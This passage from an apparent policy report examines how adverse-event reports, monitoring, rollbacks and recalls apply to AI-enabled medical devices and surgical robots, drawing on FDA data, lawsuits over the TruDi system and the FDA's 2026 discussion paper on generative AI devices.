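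The maker needs the scan and the machine's logs to find the cause. It could run the old and new models on the same scan to see whether the retrained one moved the instrument's apparent position. Without the logs, it may not be able to tell a bad match from a loose sensor. In one report on a surgical robot that lost power, the logs were not available. In a similar case from a coding guide that IMDRF (2026) published in February, a dialysis machine failed to warn of air in a line. The maker received neither the product nor its logs, and recorded the cause as "not established".

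The FDA removes trade secrets and patients' personal details before it publishes a report, and it generally can't disclose which hospital sent it. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether five reports came from five hospitals or from one with a faulty machine. The 510(k) number may not show whether a device had been updated, because it stays the same if the update needed no new submission. Researchers who want to compare a device before and after an update have to rely on someone having written the version number in the description.

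### Wrong predictions that nobody reports

A surgeon may notice when an instrument is in the wrong place. But if a model misses a collapsed lung on an X-ray and the radiologist misses it too, the radiologist has no reason to report anything. If a second X-ray reveals the collapse, the hospital may attribute the mistake to the radiologist, who signed the report. If the radiologist catches the model's error, the patient is not harmed and the hospital does not have to report it.

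Britain's device regulator considers indirect harm the most likely result of a software incident and warns that incidents may not be obvious, according to Citeline's *MHRA Issues Guidance On Recognizing And Reporting Medtech Software Adverse Events*.

Even a clinician who knows about the error may not consider it a malfunction. A model with a sensitivity of 92% misses 8% of cases even when it works exactly as its maker claims. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that puts a patient's chance of having a disease at 80%. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the model may still be right, since it also implied a 20% chance of that. But if it gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, something is wrong with the model, and no one can find that out without collecting the patients'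 results.

An update can therefore do considerable harm without producing an unusual event. Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 hospitals use the X-ray model and each sees 50 patients with a collapsed lung a year. An update lowers the model's sensitivity from 92% to 88%. Missed cases across all the hospitals rise from 800 to 1,200 a year, but each hospital has an average of six instead of four, a difference that could easily be chance.

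If the labelling states 92%, the drop to 88% arguably meets the US definition of a malfunction. Under the rules, a maker can also learn of an urgent problem from a trend analysis, but that analysis can't include errors that hospitals don't report to the maker.

Babic and colleagues describe another kind of failure that leaves no record, in which doctors ignore a triage program because they find it useless. Doctors are unlikely to report this as a malfunction, so the FDA may never learn that the program has stopped helping.

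### Fourteen years of reports on surgical robots

The best-known study of MAUDE reports on surgical robots, *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016), covers machines that surgeons steered by hand. The researchers built software to search more than 2.9 million MAUDE records and extract details from the written descriptions, then checked the output manually. A July 2026 review, *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, still calls the study's data the most comprehensive available.

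"Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery" counted 10,624 reports to the FDA from 2000 to 2013, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. Manufacturers and distributors sent about 98% of the reports. Another 160 reports described an injury but were labeled "malfunction" or "other", so a search by label alone would have missed them.

Unlike most researchers who use MAUDE, Alemzadeh and colleagues could estimate how often surgeons used the device. They took the number of operations, about 1.75 million, from the maker's annual reports and presentations to investors. From 2007 onward, injuries and deaths together stayed at roughly 83 per 100,000 operations.

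Total reports, by contrast, averaged about 550 per 100,000 operations from 2004 to 2011 and then reached about 1,000 in 2013. If the robots had become twice as dangerous, injuries and deaths would probably have risen too. The researchers link part of the increase to a 2012 change in the maker's reporting practices and to publicity in early 2013 about the safety of robotic surgery.

Many malfunctions also seem to go unreported. The MAUDE figures imply a malfunction in 0.46% of operations, but individual hospitals that published their own records averaged 3%. The MAUDE rate is therefore best treated as a minimum. The gap doesn't measure illegal under-reporting, though, because these hospitals may have counted minor faults that makers don't have to report.

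The reports rarely establish what caused the harm. Researchers manually reviewed 86 deaths up to 2012. Reporters had attributed half to the ordinary risks of surgery and 7% to staff mistakes, while 31% had no usable explanation. Device malfunctions were more common in the injury reports, appearing in 254 of 410.

The team found 1,078 reports of instruments operating in unintended ways, with 52 injuries and two deaths. This category would matter especially for robots that move by themselves. It combined movements the surgeon had not commanded with instruments that would not work or that the robot did not recognise. A learned policy could cause either problem, and a future researcher would need to separate them.

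Later research on another type of robot also found mostly mechanical and electronic problems. *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* (Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues, 2024) identified 521 reports on robot-assisted hip replacements from 2017 to 2021. The reports described 546 events, of which 304 were hardware failures during surgery.

### Reports on AI-enabled devices

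Babic and colleagues examined 823 AI-enabled devices with 510(k) clearance and linked them to 943 MAUDE reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products accounted for 594 of the reports. One identifies microbes in laboratory samples, and the other is Dario, a blood-glucose meter that works with a phone app. The researchers warn against concluding that these products are unusually dangerous, since their makers may be more diligent about reporting.

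The reports often lacked basic facts. The date of the event was missing from 32% and the reporter's occupation from 30%, compared with 22% and 13% of reports on medical devices in general. None gave the location. These gaps are a particular problem for AI because a model's performance can depend on who uses it, where, and on which patients.

The labels on reports could also be misleading. The only two deaths in the set were of people who used the Dario meter. One family later said the death was unrelated to the device, and the other described serious health problems but reported nothing that implicated the device. In a report labelled as an injury, HeartFlow, which analyses heart scans, had wrongly cleared a patient who later needed urgent care. The company traced the error to one of its human analysts, not the software.

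A device with few reports can still have serious faults. WAVE, a system for monitoring patients remotely, had only two reports, but both described a failure to send emergency alerts to the right people. Neither patient suffered severe harm, though another such failure could be fatal.

Most AI-enabled devices have no reports. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, looked for reports on 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024, searching MAUDE and the safety notices that makers had issued in 18 European countries. They found nothing for 826. MAUDE held reports on 52, or 5.8%, close to the 5.2% that *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found for devices cleared up to July 2023.

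The absence of a report or notice is weak evidence that a device is safe. Makers had recalled 43 of the devices in the study, and 22 of those had neither a report nor a notice. Some of these recalls may have fixed faults before they hurt anyone, and searching by product name can miss records. The study found 25 devices with a European notice but no MAUDE report, so searching only the US database would have missed a third of the devices with a known problem.

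Reports seldom make clear whether the AI was involved. Reuters' February 2026 investigation, *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, counted at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 on devices on the FDA's list of AI devices. At least 115 of them, about 8%, mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. That share isn't an estimate of how often AI failed, because some of the 115 may concern ordinary code, and someone who reported a "wrong reading" may have been describing a fault in the model.

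The maker usually knows the most about what happened, but it also has an interest in clearing its device. Reuters found at least 16 reports claiming that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16 and that its device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It attributed some of the others to how data was displayed, and said no patient was harmed. That may be correct, but Medtronic declined to explain every case fully, so outsiders can't check its account.

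### TruDi before and after AI

The most serious public allegations about adding AI to an existing surgical device concern the TruDi Navigation System, which shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that TruDi would use machine learning. By then, the system had been on sale for about three years.

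According to Reuters, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury before the change, and has received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events since. At least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, most allegedly after the system misinformed surgeons about the location of their instruments. Fluid from around the brain reportedly leaked from one patient's nose, and a surgeon punctured the base of another patient's skull. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery.

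Both stroke patients sued in Texas. Erin Ralph had surgery on 23 June 2022 (AI Incident Database, 2026), about eight months after Acclarent announced the AI features. Donna Fernihough, who had surgery in May 2023, claims that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology before adding it to TruDi. One of the plaintiffs argues that the product was safer before the change. Reuters could not verify the allegations, and a court order keeps some of the evidence private.

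Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it distributed TruDi but did not design or make it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use during an operation where something went wrong. Integra said there was "no credible evidence" linking the system or its AI to any injury. The suits were still under way when Reuters published its investigation.

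Reports rose from fewer than three a year (eight in about three years) to about 25 a year (100 in about four years). But Reuters does not give the number of operations, so the rate per operation is unknown. Suppose, with invented figures, that surgeons used TruDi 1,000 times a year before the change and 10,000 times a year afterwards. The rate would then be about 2.7 reports per 1,000 operations before and 2.5 after, so the extra reports would reflect wider use. If surgeons had used it 1,000 times a year throughout, the rate would have risen to 25 per 1,000. The lawsuits may also have prompted people to report events they would previously have left unreported.

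Even a higher rate would not show that the learned model was the cause. Acclarent described the AI as identifying parts of the patient's anatomy and calculating the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon chooses. Most of the alleged injuries involve the displayed position of an instrument, which may depend on sensors and on matching the patient to the scan. The 2021 release could have introduced a fault in the software that displays this position, or surgeons could have relied more on a screen that showed them a route. Investigators would need the software versions and the logs from each operation to distinguish between these explanations. The public reports are not enough to support either the plaintiffs' account or Integra's.

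### The da Vinci 5 petition

Advocates for patients or consumers can file a citizen petition asking the FDA to act on such reports. On 4 February 2026, *Citizen Petition* (2026) asked the agency to seek a recall of the da Vinci 5, Intuitive's newest surgical robot, because it can lose power during an operation. The petition concerns the robot's power supply and circuit boards, not a learned model, but it shows how much work it takes to turn MAUDE reports into evidence about one fault.

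When the power fails, the surgeon can lose the camera view and control of instruments that are still inside the patient. The petitioners say the da Vinci 5's built-in pump, which keeps the abdomen inflated with gas, can fail at the same time. They estimate that a restart takes 2 to 30 minutes.

According to the petitioners, Intuitive told customers in a December 2024 letter that power fluctuations could interrupt the system and damage important circuit boards. It recommended measures such as disconnecting the equipment daily or buying an external backup power supply. The petitioners argue that Intuitive should fix the robot instead of relying on hospitals to protect it.

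The petitioners searched MAUDE for da Vinci reports with terms related to power loss and got 2,435 results. Of these, the FDA had received 928 since the start of 2025, and only 50 listed the da Vinci 5's clearance number. The petitioners read those 50 and judged that at least 17, and perhaps 35, involved the fault. They note that some reports have the wrong clearance number or none, so the search may have missed others.

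Several of the reports the petition quotes began with a hospital power cut, which the robot did not cause, and complain that the robot failed to restart properly afterwards. In other cases, staff switched to another robot or finished the operation by ordinary keyhole surgery, and one patient had to move to a different hospital. The petition also cites a gallbladder injury.

Counting the quoted reports by computer could give the wrong total. One mentions "machine learning" only in the name of a returned part, apparently a computer board. In another case, Intuitive received a separate voluntary report and found that it described the same shutdown, so a simple count could include that event twice.

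The petition does not give the number of da Vinci 5 operations, so readers cannot calculate from it how often the fault occurs. But a hazard can be worth investigating before anyone knows its rate, since even a rare loss of control could kill a patient during heart surgery. Neither Intuitive nor the FDA appears to have answered the petition publicly.

### Event codes and better reports

Regulators can search reports more reliably if everyone uses the same codes for the same problem. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) maintains codes for what went wrong with a device, which part was involved, how it affected the patient and what the investigation found. The FDA's electronic reporting system accepts these codes, according to Citeline's *Adverse Event Codes From IMDRF Now Used By FDA’s eMDR System*. In Europe, reports of serious incidents must include the device-problem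 codes, according to Casus Consulting.

The forum published its latest codes on 3 March 2026, according to its website. IMDRF's *Adverse Event Terminology Working Group Update* (2026) reports that the working group had received 380 requests for changes and accepted 128. The release notes (IMDRF, 2026) list 40 new terms, most of which cover patients' symptoms and conditions and none of which describes a new kind of device problem.

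Two codes for AI were already in use. C1010 means that an investigation found a problem with an AI model's training or validation, and D19 means that the maker traced the event to that process. IMDRF's February guide uses both codes in a hypothetical case. A chest X-ray program misses pneumonia in a 73-year-old with chronic lung disease, who then needs intensive care, and the maker finds that the program's training data included too few older patients with other illnesses.

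In the guide's example, the fault appeared only in version 2.3, after an update meant to improve the detection of other conditions. None of the codes in the model answer shows that the fault followed an update, so a regulator who searched for D19 would find the event but would have to read the description to learn about the update. A code for faults that follow an update would help. IMDRF takes requests until 1 September each year and usually publishes changes the following March, so a request made now would probably take effect in 2028.

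The codes a report receives also depend on the maker's investigation. A hospital can report a missed pneumonia, but usually only the maker can trace it to the training data. If the maker doesn't examine the model, or concludes that the radiologist was at fault, neither AI code will appear.

Babic and colleagues therefore want makers to send the FDA information that isn't tied to a single bad event. Every three months, a maker would report any significant update to its training data and any substantial change in where or how people use the device. It would also check the model's performance in different groups of patients and test whether similar patients get similar results. These checks could reveal the X-ray model's 400 extra misses, if the maker could obtain the correct diagnoses.

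They also suggest that an independent investigator review serious injuries and deaths before the manufacturer files a report. This would make the labels more accurate, but an investigation could take longer than the current 30-day reporting limit. It would probably be safer to file first and correct the report later, as the rules already allow.

The FDA's order for MIRA, a miniature surgical robot, requires the maker to report harm and updates every year, which makes it a partial model for linking the two. If makers of AI-enabled devices did the same and also reported each version's release date and how many times hospitals used it, the FDA could calculate whether reports of harm became more frequent after an update.

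## Monitoring, reversing and recalling a faulty update

Suppose again that an update lowers the X-ray model's sensitivity from 92% to 88%, and no hospital reports a problem. The maker can still find the fault if it collects data from the hospitals. It can monitor the model's inputs, its outputs, or the patients' confirmed diagnoses.

### Inputs, outputs and confirmed diagnoses

Input monitoring software compares the scans and patients reaching the model with those in its test data. It can show within days, without any diagnoses, that a hospital has bought a new scanner or begun seeing older patients. But a change in inputs is only a reason to suspect that accuracy has fallen. Input monitoring would miss this fault because the update changed the model, not the X-rays.

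Output monitoring tracks the model's outputs, such as the share of X-rays it flags. It would quickly expose a version that flagged nothing or half of all patients, but a smaller fault would barely change that share. If both versions have a specificity of 90% and 50 of every 1,000 X-rays show a collapsed lung, the old version flags 141 X-rays and the faulty one flags 139.

A hospital can measure a model's accuracy directly only by checking its outputs against confirmed diagnoses, which often arrive late or never. Hospitals usually discover a missed collapsed lung within days, but a missed tumour may go unnoticed for a year or more. Cases that both the model and the radiologist missed are the most likely to be absent from the records. Treatment can also make a correct alarm look false, because a patient treated in response to it may never deteriorate.

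The maker can fill some of these gaps by paying radiologists to reread a random sample of unflagged scans. In the example, the faulty version leaves 861 of every 1,000 X-rays unflagged, including six with a collapsed lung, so a radiologist would have to reread more than 140 scans on average to find one miss.

A surgical robot can log every time the surgeon takes back control, which gives its maker another source of monitoring data. These data are available immediately and don't require a diagnosis, although a surgeon who trusts the robot too much may not intervene when it errs.

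### How quickly an alarm would sound

A control chart is a simple way to decide when a bad run of results is too bad to be chance. Suppose the 200 hospitals that use the X-ray model see 10,000 patients with a collapsed lung a year, and the maker learns every diagnosis. It sets up the chart as follows:

1. It groups the confirmed cases into batches of 500, which takes about 18 days per batch.
2. At a sensitivity of 92%, it expects 40 misses per batch. The standard deviation, the typical size of the chance variation, is about six.
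3. It sets the alarm at three standard deviations above the expected number, which means 59 or more misses.

A sound model would set off this alarm in about 0.2% of batches, or once in 26 years. The faulty version averages 60 misses per batch and has a 58% chance of triggering the alarm each time, so the maker would notice after about a month on average.

| Who keeps the chart | Alarm | Average time between false alarms | Average delay in finding the fault |
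|---|---|---|---|
| Maker, with every diagnosis | 59 misses in 500 cases | 26 years | 1 month |
| Maker, with every diagnosis | 53 misses in 500 cases | 2 years | 3 weeks |
| Maker, with one diagnosis in ten | 59 misses in 500 cases | 260 years | 10 months |
| One hospital, with every diagnosis | 10 misses in 50 cases | 175 years | 14 years |

These delays don't include the time needed to confirm a diagnosis. Other charts, which add up small excesses from one batch to the next, can detect a modest fault sooner at the same false-alarm rate. But one hospital with 50 cases a year can't detect a fault quickly with any chart.

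The maker also has to monitor each version separately. If only half of the hospitals have installed the update, the overall miss rate rises from 8% to 10% instead of 12%, and the average delay in detecting the fault grows from one month to almost six. A separate chart for the hospitals with the new version would reveal the fault in about two months.

### What makers must monitor

No general US rule requires device makers to measure how accurate their models are in use. Makers must handle complaints and report serious harm, and the FDA can order a study of a particular device, as it did for MIRA.

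For a device with a change control plan, the FDA also asks how the maker will track harmful events for different updates, how it will notice worse performance in some groups of patients, and whether it will have criteria for returning devices to a previous version. It asks how the maker will count misdiagnoses that don't qualify as reportable events, which would cover the X-ray model's extra misses. If the maker has no plan to monitor performance in proportion to risk, the FDA asks why it doesn't need one. These questions are not binding, but once the FDA authorises the change control plan, the maker must carry out any monitoring in its modification protocol.

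In September 2025 the agency asked the public how to monitor AI-enabled devices more generally. It said in *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World* (2025) that makers test many devices mainly on past cases or fixed benchmarks, which can't predict how the devices will behave as conditions change. It asked which measures and data sources people use, what prompts them to investigate further, and how they respond when performance falls. The agency did not propose a policy. Comments closed on 1 December 2025.

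No binding rule has followed so far. In January 2025, the FDA issued draft guidance on managing AI-enabled devices throughout their life, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. Michelle Tarver, who heads the agency's device centre, said in April 2026 that the centre planned to finalise it, according to MedTech Dive. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI and surgical robots were among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

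In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. According to Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), the FDA paper suggests repeating benchmark tests periodically, having clinicians review samples of a device's output, and watching for declining performance. The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before authorisation in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Lenz, a regulatory specialist at a law firm, notes that the agency has suggested this trade before but has been reluctant to make it, and that it may need new legal powers to carry out the monitoring ideas.

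The trade would be risky if monitoring were as slow as in the third row of the table, because patients would bear the extra uncertainty for most of a year. The FDA's discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The law firm Covington, in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), thinks formal policy could be months or years away.

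Articles 83 to 86 of the EU device regulation already require every maker to actively collect and analyse data on its devices in use. The maker must update its safety report every year for devices in classes IIb and III, and at least every two years for class IIa. Its surveillance plan must include indicators and threshold values for reassessing the balance of benefit and risk. The maker chooses these itself, however, so one that counts only complaints could miss a fall in its device's sensitivity.

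Article 72 of the AI Act will make it harder to rely on complaints. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, to check that it still meets the Act's requirements, including accuracy. A device maker can build this into its existing surveillance plan. Hospitals will also have to monitor the system according to the maker's instructions and tell the maker about risks. For medical devices, these duties will matter mainly from August 2028.

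### How far hospitals monitor models

Many US hospitals do some of their own testing of predictive models. In the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey, about 65% of hospitals said they used such models. Of those, 61% had evaluated a model's accuracy on their own data, and 44% had evaluated one for bias. These figures probably overstate how many hospitals monitor models in use, since a hospital that tested a model once before switching it on could answer yes. The survey also covered many models that are not medical devices.

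Because a single hospital sees so few cases, hospitals need to pool their data. ECRI (2026), a healthcare safety nonprofit, announced on 3 December 2026 that the FDA had given it a contract to monitor how AI-enabled devices perform in use. The work is at an early stage, and two weeks before the announcement, Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reported that ECRI was still looking for US hospitals to help develop its evaluation framework. ECRI's Marcus Schabacker also urged hospitals buying AI devices to decide in advance how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline.

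### When going back is unsafe

Once the maker confirms that an update is faulty, it can restore the previous version. This is often the quickest remedy, because the maker has already tested that version and hospitals have used it. But conditions may have changed since hospitals last used it.

Suppose the faulty update also taught the X-ray model to read images from a new type of machine. The update lowers sensitivity from 92% to 88% on the original machines but raises it from 70% to 88% on the new ones. Restoring the old version would lower sensitivity from 88% to 81% at a hospital that takes half of its X-rays on each type, but raise it from 88% to 92% at a hospital with only the original machines. The maker would have to restore the old version only at some sites, or tell hospitals not to use it on the new machines.

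Reverting to the previous version also restores every fault that the update had fixed, including any security hole. The old version may not be able to read settings or records that the new one saved. Staff may also have adapted to the update. Intensive-care nurses used to few false alarms may respond too readily, or lose patience, when the version with more false alarms returns. A surgical robot's previous software might not recognise an instrument that the hospital has started using since the update. Nobody should switch versions during an operation.

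If neither version is safe, the hospital can turn the AI function off. For the X-ray model, radiologists would go back to reading scans in their usual order, which is safe only if the hospital still has enough radiologists. Before releasing a new version, a maker needs to test a return to the old one on the machines and data that hospitals will have when they switch back.

### Corrections, removals and recalls

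In the United States, 21 CFR Part 806 applies when a maker fixes or withdraws a device already in use. A correction is a repair, modification or similar action that leaves the device where it is, and a removal takes it elsewhere. The maker must report a correction or removal to the FDA within 10 working days of starting it if the purpose is to reduce a risk to health or to remedy a legal violation that may pose one. For other corrections and removals, the maker keeps a record of its reasons for not reporting them.

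A recall is a correction or removal of a product that the FDA considers illegal and would otherwise take legal action against (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025, *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*). Makers start nearly all recalls voluntarily, but the FDA can order one if a maker fails to act on a danger to health. An update that only improves a device is not a recall if nothing was wrong with the device.

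The FDA sorts recalls into three classes. In class I, there is a reasonable probability that the product will cause death or serious harm. In class II, it may cause temporary or reversible harm, or there is a remote chance of serious harm. In class III, harm is unlikely. Device classes are numbered in the opposite order, with class III for the highest-risk devices.

Makers usually correct faulty software with another update, which can introduce new faults. Even if the fix needs no new 510(k), the maker can't simply repeat its earlier tests, because the faulty version passed them. It must add test cases that expose the fault and check that the repair has not made the model worse for other patients. In the meantime, it can tell hospitals to stop relying on the model's output.

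Under the EU device regulation, such a fix is a field safety corrective action. The maker must report it to the national authority before carrying it out, except in an emergency, and must send users a safety notice.

### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched the FDA's recall database in November 2024 for recalls of 950 AI-enabled devices. Makers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), in 182 recall events. The team counted each device under each recall number separately, so one fault could produce several events. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 events, and delayed or lost functions for 44.

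The FDA still listed 108 of the events as unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years. Some patients may have remained exposed to a known fault for years, although a recall can also stay open because the maker has not finished the paperwork.

Of the 182 recall events, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for 510(k) devices in general. That share partly reflects how new many AI-enabled devices are, since a device cleared in 2024 can't yet have had a late recall. The team's survival analysis, which allows for this, still shows more recalls early on, with an estimated 3.4% of devices first recalled within a year, 6.5% within three years and 8.2% within five. Early recalls suggest faults that tests before sale could have caught, but they may also reflect makers watching new products more closely.

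After adjusting for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty, researchers found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Ren and colleagues found a similar gap in their raw figures, where makers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. The median time to recall was 458 days.

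But this gap shrank when Ren and colleagues adjusted for other features of the devices. For a typical radiology device with no known safety problems, they estimated a one-year recall risk of 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped almost entirely. Hardware mattered more. Makers had recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with a machine, compared with 2.1% of standalone software. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for this difference, so the link they found between missing tests and recalls may partly exist because machines have more parts that can fail. Clinical testing may well reduce recalls, but neither study could show by how much.

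Chen and colleagues looked at the causes that manufacturers and the FDA recorded for 162 recalls of AI-enabled devices up to March 2024. Software accounted for 75 (46%), compared with 9% of recalls of other 510(k) devices. Almost all of the 75 were recorded as "software design" faults.

Changes to software, manufacturing, labelling or suppliers caused only 11 of the 162 recalls (7%), against 5% for other 510(k) devices. With so few cases, that difference could easily be chance. The count may also be too low, because makers were still investigating 37 of the recalls and a fault introduced by an update could be listed under "software design". The list of causes has no category for training data or retraining, so it's impossible to tell from these records how often a retrained model led to a recall.

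All three studies also miss updates that repaired a fault without being labelled as recalls. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which is especially important for AI because makers can fix a model remotely.

### Recalls of surgical robots

FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* database lists 31 recalls posted between November 2021 and July 2026 for computer-controlled surgical systems, the category that includes Intuitive's da Vinci. Intuitive accounts for 29 of them. Two were class I, one by Asensus in October 2023 and one by Intuitive in May 2026. Eleven recalls were posted in the first seven months of 2026, compared with four in all of 2025, but the list doesn't include causes.

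MedDeviceGuide's *FDA Product Code NAY* does give causes, for 246 recalls in an extract of FDA data going back to 2005:

| Recorded cause | Recalls |
|---|---|
| Device design | 67 |
| Control of process changes | 41 |
| Faulty materials or components | 28 |
| Design of labelling | 22 |
| Process control | 20 |
| Other, or under investigation | 68 |

Faulty materials are clearly a mechanical or electrical cause, but the larger categories mix hardware with software. According to MedDeviceGuide, "device design" includes both instrument tips that break and algorithms that miscalculate how far the robot can move, so the table can't show what share of recalls software caused. The totals also depend on the counting method. MedDeviceGuide has 42 recalls for 2024 and the FDA's list has two, probably because MedDeviceGuide counts every affected product and dates recalls by when they began, while the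 FDA uses the posting date.

Reports of harm and malfunction point mainly to mechanical wear. The FDA lists about 114,000 reports for these systems since 2021, and 43,315 of them (38%) mention material that had split, torn or been cut. None of the 50 problem codes on the page is for software. Two codes for unintended motion appear 2,745 and 2,566 times, but neither shows whether a worn cable or a programming error caused the motion.

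## When someone other than the maker changes the model

Device rules place most duties on the maker, on the assumption that the maker decides when its model changes. A US change control plan, for example, protects patients only if the maker tests each update before release. The maker can't do that if it rents the model from another company that updates it without warning, or if a hospital buys the model and retrains it.

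### Devices built on a supplier's model

A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model, such as those behind chatbots, that companies can adapt to many tasks. Suppose a company sells an app that answers patients' questions after heart surgery. The app adds medical instructions to each question, sends it to a foundation model on a supplier's servers, and checks the answer before showing it. The company controls the instructions and checks, but the supplier decides when to update or withdraw the model. The underlying model can also affect which questions a device refuses and how it formats its answers, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026).

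Such devices are still rare. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) cites one borderline case, UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. UpDoc uses a language model for conversation but follows a fixed medical protocol.

The FDA holds the device maker responsible for the finished product, whoever supplies the model. If the supplier's update could significantly affect the heart app's safety, the ordinary US rule seems to require a new 510(k), even though the app's maker changed nothing and may not know about the update.

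The maker can ask the supplier to keep running one fixed version, which is called version pinning. The maker then has something close to a locked model until the supplier retires that version. If the supplier gives three months' notice of the retirement and the FDA takes five months to clear the replacement, the maker may have to withdraw the app for two months. The pinned model also won't reflect drug warnings issued after its training, and the supplier may still change the filters around it.

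A contract can require the supplier to notify the maker of every change, which gives the maker time to test. But the supplier may not know which changes matter to heart patients, and a small maker may lack the bargaining power to get a long notice period. Hall Render also suggests terms on audit rights, incident response and contingency plans. In the EU, Article 25(4) of the AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems and their suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the maker needs, unless the Commission limits this duty for medical devices.

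The maker can also retest the app whenever the model changes, or every night in case the supplier gives no notice. Innolitics asked the FDA in 2024 whether nightly tests would be enough to catch an unannounced change. They would probably catch a large one, but patients could use the new version for almost a day first. Rare faults are harder to find. If a new version gives dangerous advice in one conversation in 1,000, a test of 200 typical questions has an 82% chance of missing it. Repeating the same questions every night may not help, because the fault may appear only with other questions.

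Hosting its own copy of the model gives the maker the most control, since no supplier can then alter or withdraw it. But the maker needs a model whose weights it can obtain, which rules out many of the strongest ones. The copy also keeps any medical errors it started with, and the maker has to fix security holes and other faults itself, often without knowing what data the supplier used for training.

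### The FDA's 2026 discussion paper

The FDA raised these problems in its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices, which asks 26 questions and sets no policy. It proposes to judge risk on two axes. One is how independently the device acts, from giving general information, through directing the user towards an action, to acting under a clinician's supervision and finally acting alone. The other is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics gives examples from the paper:

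| | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The device gives advice | Hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Whether to go to hospital with chest pain |
| The device acts alone | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starting orders for clot-dissolving drugs after a stroke |

A device can become more directive as its answers become more specific or personal, even if it avoids words such as "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. The FDA is also concerned about conversations that begin with general information and end with instructions. For devices that tell people when to seek care, the FDA counts sending too many people to hospital as a risk, as well as sending too few.

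Covington points out that the paper doesn't link positions on the grid to device classes or to particular amounts of evidence, so the maker of the heart app could place the app on the grid and still not know whether it needed a 510(k) or premarket approval.

The FDA borrows its approach to evaluation from the way doctors qualify. Examiners can't test a doctor on every patient, so they test a range of skills and then watch the doctor at work. The maker of a generative device would first test the finished product, not just the foundation model, in up to ten areas. These include recognising emergencies, staying within the device's purpose, calculating doses and giving consistent answers when a patient rewords a question.

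The maker would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. It might use past patients' records, actors playing patients, or "shadow deployment", in which the device runs during real care but its outputs do not affect treatment. It could also ask clinicians to judge the device's answers in real cases, or it could run a prospective study, though the FDA doesn't expect one for every device.

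Many medical questions have no single right answer, so the FDA suggests comparing the device with a panel of clinicians or with a "median clinician in practice". Digital Health Insights notes that it is unclear how this standard would fit with legal liability for harm. The standard could also be too low for some hospitals, because a device that matches the median clinician may be worse than the doctors it advises.

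The maker would use the results of the first evaluation as a baseline and repeat the tests after a change. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is considering a range of controls for changes, from a record in the maker's own files to authorisation before the change takes effect. The agency also asks how makers should detect and evaluate updates to a supplier's model, and how to divide monitoring among makers, clinicians, hospitals and professional bodies.

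The paper also proposes a voluntary "master file", in which a supplier would give the FDA confidential information about its model, such as its training data, known failures and commitments to announce updates. Device makers could refer to the file in their submissions, with the supplier's permission. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each maker would still have to prove that its own device was safe.

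A master file could help reviewers understand a model whose supplier won't share confidential details with device makers. But the device maker might still not see those details, so it couldn't use them to design better tests. The FDA acknowledges that suppliers have limited incentive to disclose. A supplier that earns most of its money outside medicine may see little reason to take part unless device makers consider this when choosing a supplier.

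### Why a fixed list of tests can miss a bad answer

An X-ray model that flags collapsed lungs gives one of two answers, so its maker can count each kind of error and set a limit on both. The heart app can write almost anything. Suppose its maker sets an acceptance criterion that, in at least 98% of cases where a patient describes heart attack symptoms, the app must tell them to call an ambulance.

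The supplier then updates the model. The new version passes with 99%, but it sometimes adds that the patient can take a leftover nitroglycerin tablet while waiting. Nitroglycerin can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure in a patient who has recently taken sildenafil (Viagra). The old version never suggested drugs, so the maker had no reason to test for unsafe drug advice. The maker can add a criterion after discovering the problem, but the next version may make a different mistake.

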